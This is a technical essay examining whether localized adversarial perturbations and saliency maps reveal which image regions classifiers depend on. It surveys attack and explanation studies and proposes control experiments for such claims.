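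SPARC's map comes from the classifier, so it is some evidence about what the classifier depends on. But the map exists before the attack begins, so anyone who wants to know which segments matter could read the ranking without running the attack. Saliency Attack's map comes from an object detector that doesn't use the classifier, so it is no evidence about what the classifier depends on.

The same problem affects measures of how well perturbations match a saliency map. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) calculate an interpretability score by dividing the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation inside the map's strongest region by the ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation. They set the threshold so that the region covers about 30% of the image. A perturbation of equal size everywhere would score about √0.3, or 0.55, whatever the classifier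 depends on. A perturbation confined to the region by a mask would score 1 by construction.

The score is informative when the attack can change any part of the image. Xu and colleagues compared four attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images, and the one with a penalty that favours sparse groups of pixels overlapped most with the saliency maps. So attacks without a fixed location tend to change regions that a saliency method also highlights.

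### What an attack on random segments would add

A successful map-guided attack still shows that changing the chosen pixels, say 5% of the image, is enough to flip the label. This isn't trivial, because an attack confined to the dog's face would fail on the invented classifier.

Even if perturbing one region flips a classifier's prediction, perturbing many other regions may flip it too. Suppose a guided attack flips 95% of images by changing 5% of the pixels. If attacks on random segments flip 93%, the classifier is susceptible nearly everywhere and the choice of segments hardly matters. If they flip only 30%, the chosen segments are unusually susceptible.

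When chosen segments are compared with random ones, both sets need the same total area, because under an ℓ∞ budget every extra pixel helps the attacker. The perturbations also need the same norms, since a stronger perturbation in a worse place can succeed as often as a weaker one in a better place.

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, ran a control of this kind with pixels. For a region S, they look for the smallest perturbation that flips the label while leaving everything outside S unchanged:

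ε*(S) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y and δ = 0 outside S

They rank the pixels by some measure of importance, add them to S from the top down, and take the area under the curve. A smaller area means the top-ranked pixels are easier to attack. The true minimum is too hard to compute, so they estimate it with PGD, averaging over 100 examples per dataset.

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet photographs | Handwritten digits (MNIST) |
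|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.11 | 193.75 |
| By occlusion drop | 58.46 | 104.38 |
| By gradient | 45.53 | 91.72 |
| Greedy-AS, built from attacks | 43.97 | 82.81 |

The pixels with the largest occlusion drops were much easier to attack than random ones on digits, but no easier on photographs. This casts some doubt on SPARC's use of occlusion to choose where to attack, although a result for single pixels may not hold for whole segments.

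### Evidence that susceptibility and dependence go together

Hsieh and colleagues offer a serious defence of the premise that the score moves most where the model depends on the image. They consider it natural to assume that adversarial changes work on relevant features but not on irrelevant ones. They also object to testing importance by hiding parts of the image, because this favours whatever differs most from the fill colour, so a test that uses a black fill can overlook a black dog.

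Their evidence comes from Greedy-AS, a pixel ranking they built from adversarial perturbations and tested by replacing pixels with random colours. One test starts with only the top-ranked pixels visible and gradually reveals more, so a high area under the score curve is good. On ImageNet, the area was 183.66 for Greedy-AS and 31.73 for a random ranking. The other is the removal test that Petsiuk and colleagues used for RISE, where a low area is good. The areas, which are on a different scale from those reported for RISE, were 219.52 for Greedy-AS and 314.82 for the random ranking.

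Rankings based on susceptibility did much better than chance at finding pixels that support the label. This is the best evidence that a concentrated perturbation shows what the model depends on, but it is an average over images, so it doesn't establish that the susceptible pixels in any particular image support its label.

One result also casts doubt on the removal test. SHAP, an explanation method whose ImageNet maps looked noisy, did best on it, with an area of 143.27. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP picked out adversarial artefacts, pixels that are easy to exploit but mean little. If so, removing pixels can itself work like an attack, and agreement between hiding and attacking is weaker evidence of what the model depends on than it seems.

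### A patch that leaves the object alone

An attacker can lower the correct label's score or raise a rival's. Only the former has to involve the evidence for the correct label.

*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) flipped predictions with a 42 × 42 pixel patch in a 299 × 299 image, about 2% of its area. The patch replaces the pixels beneath it. Training raises the target label's score and lowers the score of whichever label is currently highest. Karmon and colleagues trained one patch for each of 14 target labels, using random positions on 100 training images. They then placed each patch in the bottom right corner of 100 new images, where it was unlikely to cover the main object.

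With ordinary pixel values, the patches made an Inception v3 network assign the target label in 74.1% of attempts and misclassify the image in 78.9%. With values beyond the normal range, the rates were 89% and 100%. The dog or boat was still in the photograph, and the network had classified these images without relying on the corner. The patches mainly added evidence for another label, and many looked like a miniature version of the target class, with fur, eyes or other features of it.

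The position of such a patch is almost no evidence of which regions the model depends on. When Karmon and colleagues moved the patches with unrestricted values across whole images, the model stopped predicting the original label at 97% of the positions on average.

They also tested whether gradients point to the patch. Starting from an attacked image, they changed the pixels step by step until the network returned to the original label, then found the 42 × 42 window containing the largest single change. It overlapped the patch in about 0.5% of cases. A randomly placed window would overlap a corner patch in 42²/258², or 2.7%, of cases. When they instead chose the window with the largest total change, it overlapped patches with ordinary pixel values in 5.4% of cases, about twice the chance rate. The patch is known to cause the misclassification, but a gradient map of the attacked image usually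 does not highlight it.

LaVAN's patches are plainly visible, so they don't show how susceptible a corner is to a small change. Xu and colleagues observed the same division of labour in small perturbations. They removed the perturbation from one block of 13 × 13 pixels at a time and recorded how much the true label's score recovered (d₀) and how much the target's fell (dₜ). They classify each block by

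r = log₂(dₜ / d₀)

If removing a block's perturbation raises the "dog" score by 0.5 points and lowers the "wolf" score by 4, r is 3, and the block mainly promotes the wrong label, "wolf". Values above 1 count as promotion of the wrong label, and values below −1 as suppression of the correct one. In an attack that made a classifier label a badger as a computer, most of the perturbation promoted "computer".

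Xu and colleagues also tried confining a targeted attack to the region that a class activation map highlights for the true label. In their example, which changes an image's predicted label from "flatworm" to "knot", this raised the largest distortion from 0.25 to 1.2. The unrestricted attack had used a region that mattered for the "knot" label, and the region behind the original prediction was much less effective to attack. This is a single image, but it is a direct counterexample to the assumption that the region easiest to attack is the one the prediction depends on.

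### The right place with the wrong explanation

Suppose the perturbation falls on something the classifier uses, such as a dog's ear. A person looking at the map will probably assume that the ear's shape matters, but the classifier may be using a faint texture in the same pixels.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that such patterns are common. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With y = +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image.

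If a texture has a strength of +2 levels in every dog photograph and −2 in every cat photograph, it identifies the animal perfectly. An attacker who can shift it by four levels can change +2 to −2 and −2 to +2, so that the texture indicates the wrong animal every time. Ilyas and colleagues call features like this non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, including these.

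For evidence, they assigned a random new label to each photograph from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, and added a small perturbation that made a standard classifier output that label. They then trained a new classifier on the perturbed photographs with the new labels, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "ship". This classifier was right on 63.3% of unaltered test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training.

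In a harder version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so their visible contents were consistently misleading. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs and help to classify them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

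This partly supports reading perturbations as explanations. If a classifier relies on a brittle pattern, that reliance can be what makes it easy to fool by changing the pattern. But an attack can also add patterns associated with the target label where the original image had none. Even a perturbation in the right place is limited as an explanation, because Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a model that relies on brittle patterns can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

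*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests a narrower gap between non-robust features and visible ones. It proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, someone who concludes from the map that the model depends on the nose would be roughly right. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, they should also be enough to learn good general representations.

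Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks don't use features of the data. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs, meaning quirks of one trained network. To find these bugs, they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points and measured how far the perturbation shifted the copies' average output. They divided this shift by the typical distance between unaltered images of the two classes, so 0 means no shift and 1 means a full change of class.

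| Budget (levels out of 255) | Successful attacks with a shift below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

These figures are for a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. At very small budgets, most successful perturbations exploited something specific to that individual network. Such perturbations can still help us understand that network, but they are poor evidence of what such classifiers generally use to recognise a dog.

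If a newer explanation of adversarial examples is right, the perturbed region could even contain something unrelated to the class under attack. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by letting features overlap, which researchers call superposition. If a network's internal directions for "grass texture" and "dog" overlap negatively, strengthening the texture feature by 10 might lower the "dog" feature by 3. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests that attacks work by changing many features connected to the real target only by this overlap.

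The two accounts can both be true. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack together. In its synthetic dataset, where the researchers fixed in advance which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

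### When two segments carry the same evidence

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, each providing 8 points of evidence for the label "dog". The score for "dog" is the larger of the two values, and the best rival label has 5 points. An attack within the budget can reduce a dog's evidence from 8 to 4.

| Change to the image | Left dog | Right dog | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 |
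| Hide the left dog | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Hide the right dog | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Hide both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack the left dog | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Attack the right dog | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Attack both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The prediction depends only on the two dogs, but testing one segment at a time gives each dog an importance of zero because the prediction changes only when both are perturbed.

If the right dog provided 7.5 points instead of 8, the gradient would be zero on the right dog and nonzero only on the left, even though occluding the left dog would lower the score by only 0.5. A perturbation that began by following the gradient would start on the left dog, and a map of it at that stage would not show that the right dog provides nearly as many points.

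Greedy-AS deals with this by measuring how much each feature adds, on average, to random combinations of the others. In the original example, the left dog adds 8 points when the right dog is hidden and none when the right dog is visible, so its average contribution is 4. The right dog's average is also 4. SPARC's random masks should catch some of these cases too.

The opposite interaction can make the separate drops add up to more than the original score. If the classifier took the smaller of the two values, hiding either dog would lower the score from 8 to 0, so the two drops would total 16.

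### How segments shape the answer

Changing only the segment size can reverse a ranking. In the example of the dog on the lawn, suppose the classifier adds its 5 points for the face whenever at least two of the eyes, muzzle and ears are visible. If the whole face is one segment, hiding it lowers the score by 5 points, and the face ranks first. If a finer setting splits the face into those three parts, hiding any one of them doesn't change the score. The body then ranks first with 2 points, and the sky, which the prediction doesn't depend on at all, comes second.

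How a method adjusts for segment size also affects which segments rank highest. Suppose a segment of 1,000 pixels has 200 strongly changed ones, and a segment of 50 pixels has 20. The large segment ranks first by count, but AXAI divides by size and ranks the small one first, 40% to 20%. Both calculations are reasonable, but they measure different things, the amount of strong change in a segment and its density.

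Because superpixel borders follow colour, a black dog on a dark sofa may share a segment with a cushion, and the effect of changing that segment can't be attributed to either one specifically. Other evidence depends on more than one segment. The outline of a dark dog against a pale wall is a contrast between two segments, and brightening the dog by four levels weakens it exactly as much as darkening the wall by four levels, so the perturbation could end up on the wall even though the classifier uses the dog's shape.

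### Controls that would support the inference

A study could make a sound case from a concentrated perturbation to dependence if it included these controls:

1. Attack random segments with the same total area, the same norms and the same number of queries. With 19 random sets per image, the chosen set would be the easiest to attack by luck alone only once in 20 images.
2. Record the scores of the correct label and the winning label separately, and remove the perturbation from one segment at a time. This shows whether the attack weakened the original evidence or added evidence for something else.
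3. Hide the region in the unaltered image, and also show it alone. Use several fills, including plausible image content, since a result that holds only for black squares may be about black squares. Even realistic fills can fall outside what the model has learned to handle, a problem that *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) raises for tests that alter the input.
4. Hide segments in combination, and hold each region fixed while attacking everything else. If the attack becomes much harder, the fixed region was supporting the label. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) does this with mathematical guarantees, but its method doesn't always suit models as large as those for ImageNet. An ordinary attack gives a cheaper estimate.
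5. Repeat the analysis with coarser segments, finer segments and plain squares. A region that matters only under one division of the image is probably a product of that division.
6. Try the perturbation on retrained copies of the model and after small crops and rotations. When Crawford and colleagues deliberately made perturbations that didn't transfer to the copies, about 86% of the images returned to their original label after such changes. Ordinary PGD images kept the wrong label about 95% of the time.
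7. Run the whole procedure on a classifier with a known answer, for instance one trained on images where a small mark determines the label. First confirm that the classifier has learned to use the mark, because it may not have.
8. To claim that the classifier uses the shape of an ear, and not just something within the ear's pixels, change the shape while keeping the texture, and then the texture while keeping the shape.

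## Experiments on which regions classifiers depend on

Several experiments come close to one of these controls, though most had a different purpose. Some attacks have no fixed location, so their final location is an experimental result. Others are confined to a region that a saliency map highlights, or to a known segment that explanation methods then have to find. A few studies alter the object or the background directly instead of using an attack. The results mainly apply to older convolutional networks, because most of this work predates 2025 and the 2025 attack below targets VGG-16, a network design from 2014.

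### Attacks without a fixed location

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, let a targeted attack change any pixel but made it costly to change many parts of the image. Their method, StrAttack, is the sparse-group attack that overlapped most with saliency maps in the same group's 2019 comparison. It divides an ImageNet photograph into squares of 13 × 13 pixels and adds this penalty to the attack's loss:

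‖δ in square 1‖₂ + ‖δ in square 2‖₂ + …

Two perturbations with the same ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms can have different penalties, as in this example with two groups of two pixels.

| Changes in each group | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Group penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) and (0, 0) | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| (3, 0) and (4, 0) | 7 | 5 | 7 |

During optimisation, one step lowers each group's norm by a fixed amount, or sets the group to zero if its norm is smaller than that amount. If the amount is 1, a norm of 5 becomes 4 and a norm of 0.8 becomes 0.

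StrAttack and the C&W attack (named after Carlini and Wagner) both succeeded every time on 100 ImageNet images with nine random target labels each. C&W minimises the ℓ2 norm without a group penalty. In the average case, C&W changed 98% of the colour values and StrAttack changed 20%. StrAttack's more concentrated perturbation had a larger ℓ2 norm, 1.06 compared with 0.68 for C&W.

Xu and colleagues then measured each perturbation's overlap with the class activation map for the true label, using the interpretability score described earlier. Across 500 examples, the score averaged 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for C&W. Squaring these averages suggests that roughly 59% and 42% of the perturbation's energy (the sum of its squared changes) fell inside the region. If the region covered 30% of the image, as in the 2019 study, both attacks would have changed it disproportionately, but a large part of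 each perturbation would still lie elsewhere.

The smaller changes in a perturbation also matter. When Xu and colleagues kept only the largest changes in the C&W perturbations, matching the number of values StrAttack changes, only 6.7% of the perturbations still worked. A map of the strongest changes in an ordinary perturbation can therefore leave out most of what makes the attack succeed.

In some examples, the location of the perturbation depends on the target label. When StrAttack makes a classifier label an ostrich as a "unicycle", the perturbed area matches the shape of a unicycle's frame. In a photograph with both a pug and a street sign, the perturbation weakens the evidence for "pug" where the pug is and strengthens the evidence for "street sign" where the sign is. The overlap with class activation maps is evidence that susceptible regions and important regions tend to coincide, but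 a perturbation can also show where changes to the image most easily lead the classifier to a different label.

An attack can also concentrate a perturbation by limiting how many values it changes. *SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) uses the masked form of a localised attack, x + s ⊙ p, where p is the noise and s is the mask. The entries of s lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most k, and no entry of p exceeds ε. In each round, the attack finds the k positions where raising the mask would help most and moves s part of the way towards them, while also updating p. The same optimisation produces both s and p, so no saliency map guides the result.

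On 5,000 ImageNet images with random target labels, the attack reached a 100% success rate against both Inception v3 and ResNet-50 by changing 600 of the 268,203 colour values (0.2%) by up to 100 levels each. With changes of at most 10 levels, it had to change 5,000 values (1.9%) to reach 100%.

In one example from Imtiaz and colleagues, most of the changed pixels lie inside the box that a human annotator drew around the object. Their measure of this overlap is hard to interpret. It divides the number of values in both the box and the mask of changed values by the number in either. Suppose the box covers 40% of the image, or about 107,000 values. A mask of 600 values entirely inside the box would score 0.6%, and one scattered evenly over the image would score 0.2%. Both scores are close to zero because the masks are tiny, even though the first could not be better placed. It would be more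 informative to compare the share of changed values inside the box with the box's share of the image. Even then, the box shows where people see the object, and the classifier may use only part of that region or rely on something outside it.

In *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that first chooses one of eight broad categories, such as "vehicle" or "bird", and then a specific label within it. Their attack uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an explanation method that assigns a relevance of 1 to the chosen label and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their positive contributions. For example, if two units contribute 3 and 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25 of it.

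The attack changes the image to reduce the relevance map of the current label and strengthen that of the runner-up. Some overlap between the perturbation and the relevance map is therefore built into the method, and Heidarizadeh and colleagues show it only in example pictures. In one, the attack moves the relevance from a car to the person inside it, and the broad category changes from "vehicle" to "clothes". This suggests where the network could find evidence for "clothes", but it doesn't show which parts of the car had supported "vehicle".

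Targeting the relevance map also made the attack less efficient. With changes of up to 10 levels, it altered the broad category assigned to 87.1% of 1,000 images. DeepFool, a standard attack that searches for the nearest border between two labels, succeeded on all of them with changes whose ℓ2 norm, relative to the image, was about one sixth as large.

### Attacks inside a highlighted region

The class activation maps described earlier require a network that averages its final feature maps. Grad-CAM extends the idea to other convolutional networks by computing each feature map's weight from gradients. The weight is the average rate at which the class score rises with the values in that map. Grad-CAM adds up the weighted maps and sets any negative values to zero.

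In *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Image Patches Based on Network Explanations*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020) used Grad-CAM to choose where to attack. They first tested the highlighted regions on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell by at most 3% when they blacked out everything outside the region, and by at least 60% when they blacked out the region itself.

The size of the regions weakens this evidence of dependence. In Qian and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, the perturbation changed 2,333 of the 3,072 colour values in an average image, or 76%. If the hiding test used regions of similar size, it compared hiding three quarters of the picture with hiding one quarter. A random region covering three quarters of a photograph would probably also preserve most predictions. They don't report a test with other regions of equal area.

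The attack results also don't show whether a different region of the same size would have worked just as well. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on every image, compared with 97.7% for PGD and 99.3% for C&W, but the region it changed covered about 65% of the image. It was compared only with attacks on the whole image and with much smaller visible patches, such as LaVAN's.

The reported reduction in perturbation size is also doubtful. For PGD on ImageNet, the paper gives an ℓ2 norm of 373.95 over 150,528 values and a largest change of 0.93. That norm implies a root-mean-square change of 0.96, but a root-mean-square change can't be larger than the largest change, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or on a different scale.

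Raising the Grad-CAM threshold made the permitted region smaller without lowering the success rate. Qian and colleagues take this to confirm that the most highlighted pixels mainly determine the classification. But the result would be the same if the network were susceptible almost everywhere in the image, because attacking any large enough region would then succeed. An attack on the least highlighted pixels, with the same area and budget, would distinguish the two explanations.

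*CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) uses a finer saliency map than Grad-CAM's. It feeds the network enlarged copies of the image, up to about 1,000 pixels wide, and averages the resulting feature maps and gradients before combining them.

The attack doesn't forbid changes outside the salient region but makes them costly. It runs PGD towards the label that the network considers least likely, with the objective

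loss for the target label + 50 × ‖δ ⊙ (1 − Ψ)‖₂

where Ψ is the saliency map, scaled from 0 to 1. A change at a pixel with Ψ = 1 costs nothing extra, and a change where Ψ = 0.2 counts at 80% of its size. On ResNet-50 and the full ImageNet validation set, this reduced the norm of the PGD perturbation by an average of 56.5%, while what Jalwana and colleagues call the fooling confidence stayed at 99.99%.

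Part of this reduction would happen with any map, because the penalty itself makes the perturbation smaller and ordinary PGD has no such penalty. If Ψ were 0.5 everywhere, for example, the penalty would be 25 × ‖δ‖₂. One could test how much location contributes by keeping the penalty but using a different photograph's saliency map, or by randomly shuffling the map's values. If the norm still fell by half, the map's locations would have contributed nothing to the reduction.

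Jalwana and colleagues also propose using adversarial perturbations as a sanity check for saliency maps, arguing that attacks and saliency methods have the same objective. A map could then pass the check by highlighting the pixels that are easiest to exploit. That may be a reasonable test of whether a map shows where a classifier is susceptible to attack, but using it to test whether a map shows what the classifier depends on assumes that those pixels are the ones it depends on.

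### Attacks at a known location

If an attack can change only one segment, any new label must result from a change in that segment. This gives researchers a way to test explanation methods, because they can ask whether a method's map of the attacked image points to the segment. One of the methods they test most often, LIME, works with superpixels. As Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022) describe in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, it has these steps:

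1. Divide the image into segments and represent it as a list of ones, one for each segment.
2. Create many copies of the list with some of the ones replaced by zeros, and hide the corresponding segments in the image.
3. Read the class score for each of these images.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the list, giving more weight to images that are closer to the original.
5. Treat each segment's coefficient in the linear model as its importance.

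In the earlier example of a dog's face, its body and some grass, if all masks have equal weight, LIME's coefficient for the face is the average "dog" score with the face visible minus the average with it hidden, or 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55. The coefficient for the body is 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35, and the coefficient for the grass is zero. The linear model predicts a score of 1.025 for the complete dog, but the true score is 0.9. It overestimates the score because it can't represent the overlap between the evidence from the face and the body.

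For *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) took 112 photographs themselves, to be sure that Inception v3, the network they attacked, had not been trained on them. They divided each photograph with the Felzenszwalb algorithm, which builds segments by linking pixels of similar colour, and attacked up to ten of the largest segments separately. Each attack tried to make the network classify the image as "wolf spider". After they discarded failed attempts, 608 attacked images remained.

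This procedure is also close to the control that SPARC lacks, because Göpfert and colleagues chose the segments by size, not importance. They made at most 1,120 attempts, so at least 54% succeeded, an average of more than five segments per photograph. Small regions that are enough to flip the label therefore seem common in this network. However, Göpfert and colleagues don't report the size of the perturbations, and far fewer segments might have worked under a tighter limit.

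Göpfert and colleagues then compared LIME with a plain gradient map and with guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. They scored each explanation by dividing the number of pixels in both the explanation and the attacked segment by the number in either. If a segment has 1,000 pixels and an explanation marks 1,500, of which 800 are in the segment, the score is 800/1,700, or 0.47. They ranked the three methods for each image and each of 20 explanation sizes. LIME had an average rank of 1.36, guided backpropagation 2.06 and the plain gradient 2.58. In the example they plot, all three did much better than random pixels.

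The comparison favours LIME, because LIME always returns whole segments and the attacked area was always a whole segment. Hoedt and colleagues tried to make the test fairer. They let PGD perturb the entire image, divided the perturbation into SLIC segments or a 4 × 4 grid, and averaged the gradient maps within the same segments. They then took the three segments that each explanation method ranked as most important for the new label, added only those pieces of the perturbation to the original image, and checked whether the label still changed. The table gives the percentage of images for which it did.

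| Network | LIME, SLIC | Gradient, SLIC | LIME, grid | Gradient, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.5 | 57.8 | 41.1 | 41.5 |
| VGG16 | 55.4 | 40.6 | 28.1 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7 | 27.1 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| DenseNet161 | 37.8 | 22.8 | 13.9 | 12.3 |
| Inception v3 | 40.9 | 26.5 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

The SLIC columns look much better than the grid columns, but SLIC returned only about 11 segments per image when asked for 16, so three segments cover about 27% of an image on average, compared with 19% for three grid squares. When Hoedt and colleagues kept the same share of segments from each method, LIME still worked better with SLIC, but the gradient methods worked better with squares. For four of the five networks, the three segments LIME chose failed to reproduce the attack on more than 40% of images, so the effective part of a whole-image perturbation often covers more than a quarter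 of the image.

Hoedt and colleagues also used a baseline that ignores the classifier and selects the segments where the perturbation has the largest norm. On images, the explanation methods did at least as well as this baseline. The baseline will tend to pick the largest SLIC segments, because PGD changes most values by similar amounts and the ℓ2 norm then grows with the size of the segment.

On audio, LIME did worse than the baseline for almost any number of segments. The classifier detected singing, and the segments were rectangles in a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Three LIME segments flipped only 32% of the labels from "sing" to "no sing" and 41% in the other direction.

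In a further test, similar to that of Göpfert and colleagues, Hoedt and colleagues kept only one, three or five segments of the perturbation. They used only cases where these segments were enough to change the label, and tested whether each explanation method could find them. When only one segment had changed, the methods missed it more often than not. They conclude that explanation methods have difficulty finding the parts of an input that are really relevant to a prediction.

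That conclusion goes too far, because the segment that switches the prediction may not be the one the new prediction mainly depends on. Suppose a photograph scores 7.0 for "dog" and 6.9 for "wolf", with all the evidence for "wolf" coming from the animal's fur. A small change to the grass raises "wolf" to 7.1 and switches the prediction, but 6.9 of those points still come from the fur. An accurate explanation of "wolf" would highlight the fur, and this test would count it as wrong.

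Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge that pixels outside the attacked region can still contribute to both labels. A better test would be to map which pixels contribute to the "wolf" score before and after the attack, then subtract one map from the other. In the example, the fur would cancel out and the grass would remain.

### Altering the object or the background

The most direct way to study how much a classifier depends on a region is to change what the region shows. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues built ImageNet-9, a dataset that groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and separates objects from backgrounds. This let them show a classifier the object alone, the background alone, or the object pasted onto a different background.

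Pasting an object onto a new background creates artificial edges, which could confuse the classifier whatever the background shows. ImageNet-9 controls for this by comparing images whose new background comes from another photograph of the same class with images whose new background comes from a random class. If accuracy were 85% on the first set and 75% on the second, the 10-point difference would measure the effect of the background's content, since both sets contain the same kind of artificial edge.

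Xiao and colleagues found that classifiers did better than chance when shown only the background of an image. When the researchers searched for the most damaging background for each object, classifiers misclassified up to 87.5% of the objects that they recognised without a background. More accurate models tended to depend less on the background.

A perturbation on the background may therefore be relevant to how the model classifies ordinary photographs. Dong and colleagues found that noise on the object was more effective than the same amount on the background, but they were comparing how susceptible the two regions are to attack. A model can still use the background as evidence even if its pixels are harder to exploit.

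RIVAL10 uses noise instead of new content. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes*, collected outlines of the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet images from ten classes. They added random noise to either the object or the background and compared the accuracy. Their measure is

relative foreground sensitivity = (A_b − A_f) / (2 × min(Ā, 1 − Ā))

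where A_b is the accuracy with noise on the background, A_f the accuracy with noise on the object, and Ā the average of the two. The denominator is the largest difference possible for that average. If accuracy is 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the average is 70%, the largest possible difference is 60 points, and the sensitivity is 20/60, or 0.33. Dividing in this way stops a model from looking insensitive merely because noise hardly affects it anywhere.

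Random noise isn't aimed at a particular label, so it is less likely than an attack to exploit a brittle pattern. It still doesn't fully separate how much a model depends on a region from how easily noise disrupts it, since a model may use a region and still recognise it easily through noise. The tests covered convolutional networks and vision transformers, and included CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions. Relative foreground sensitivity was lower in models trained by contrasting examples, as CLIP is, and in ResNets after adversarial training. In transformers it rose as the noise got stronger, so the balance between object and background sensitivity in these models depends on the noise level.

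### The side effects of hiding a segment

LIME, occlusion tests and many tests of saliency maps use the classifier's scores on images with segments removed. The experimenter has to fill each removed segment with something. Filling it with black removes its content but also adds a black shape with sharp edges, and either change may lower the score.

Superpixels can make occlusion tests more misleading because their borders follow the contours in the photograph. Blacking out a dog can leave its outline visible. If the classifier uses that outline, its score may hardly change, making the dog look unimportant. Blacking out a patch of sky can make the sky look important by adding a dark shape that resembles some other object.

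In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that blacking out parts of an image can push a convolutional network towards labels unrelated to the photograph. They call this effect missingness bias. An explanation method then attributes the effect of the black areas to the content they hide.

Vision transformers can avoid this problem. A typical one divides a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so an experimenter can leave some out without filling anything in. Jain and colleagues found that leaving tokens out made the network's predictions more stable and explanations more reliable.

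A superpixel's border usually cuts through some patches, and the experimenter has to drop or keep each of those patches whole. Along a curved outline, this can add or remove a strip up to 16 pixels wide. The network may also have been trained only on complete sets of tokens, so leaving some out is still a departure from normal input, though a milder one.

### The choice of segments and edges

Softening the edges of a hidden segment can also reduce the side effects of hiding it, and this works for any network. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested how much such choices matter. They ran more than 300 versions of the usual procedure, each with a different combination of segments, masks and formulas, on 1,000 ImageNet images with AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

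A map's quality score combines the removal test used for RISE with its reverse, which hides the least important pixels first and should leave the class score high for a long time. The score is the average class score in the reversed test minus the average in the removal test, so a random ranking would score about zero.

The table gives results for LIME and RISE with a 7 × 7 grid and with SLIC set to 49 segments. The same filter softens the edges in all of them. In the "per pixel" rows, a pixel near a border gets a weighted average of the scores of the surrounding segments. A pixel halfway between a segment scoring 0.8 and one scoring 0.2 would get 0.5.

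| Segments | Importance | LIME | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Per segment | 15.0 | 15.8 |
| Grid | Per pixel | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| SLIC | Per segment | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| SLIC | Per pixel | 18.2 | 18.8 |

Replacing squares with superpixels raised the per-segment score by more than two points, while LIME and RISE differed by less than one point when they used the same segments. Two studies can therefore produce different maps of the same network because only one used SLIC superpixels. But the score is computed by hiding pixels, so it may also be high for segments whose removal disturbs the network in other ways.

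All of these versions used soft edges, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with hard ones. Softening also weakens the mask on thin segments. The filter averages over distances of about 10 pixels, so in the middle of a long strip 5 pixels wide, the softened mask hides only about 20% of the original content. A dog's tail or a bicycle spoke could seem unimportant because the mask barely covered it.

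The number of masks mattered more than the shape of the segments. These scores are averages over all the types of segment.

| Masks | LIME | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden segment at a time, at most 50 images | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 50 random masks | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400 random masks | 24.1 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 random masks | 25.8 | 25.6 |

LIME performs badly with 50 random masks because it estimates up to 49 coefficients and a constant from 50 scores, which leaves almost no extra data to average out the noise. RISE performs better, but still much worse than it does with thousands of masks. A ranking from as few masks as SPARC uses can therefore be good enough to guide an attack but still be a poor account of what the model depends on.

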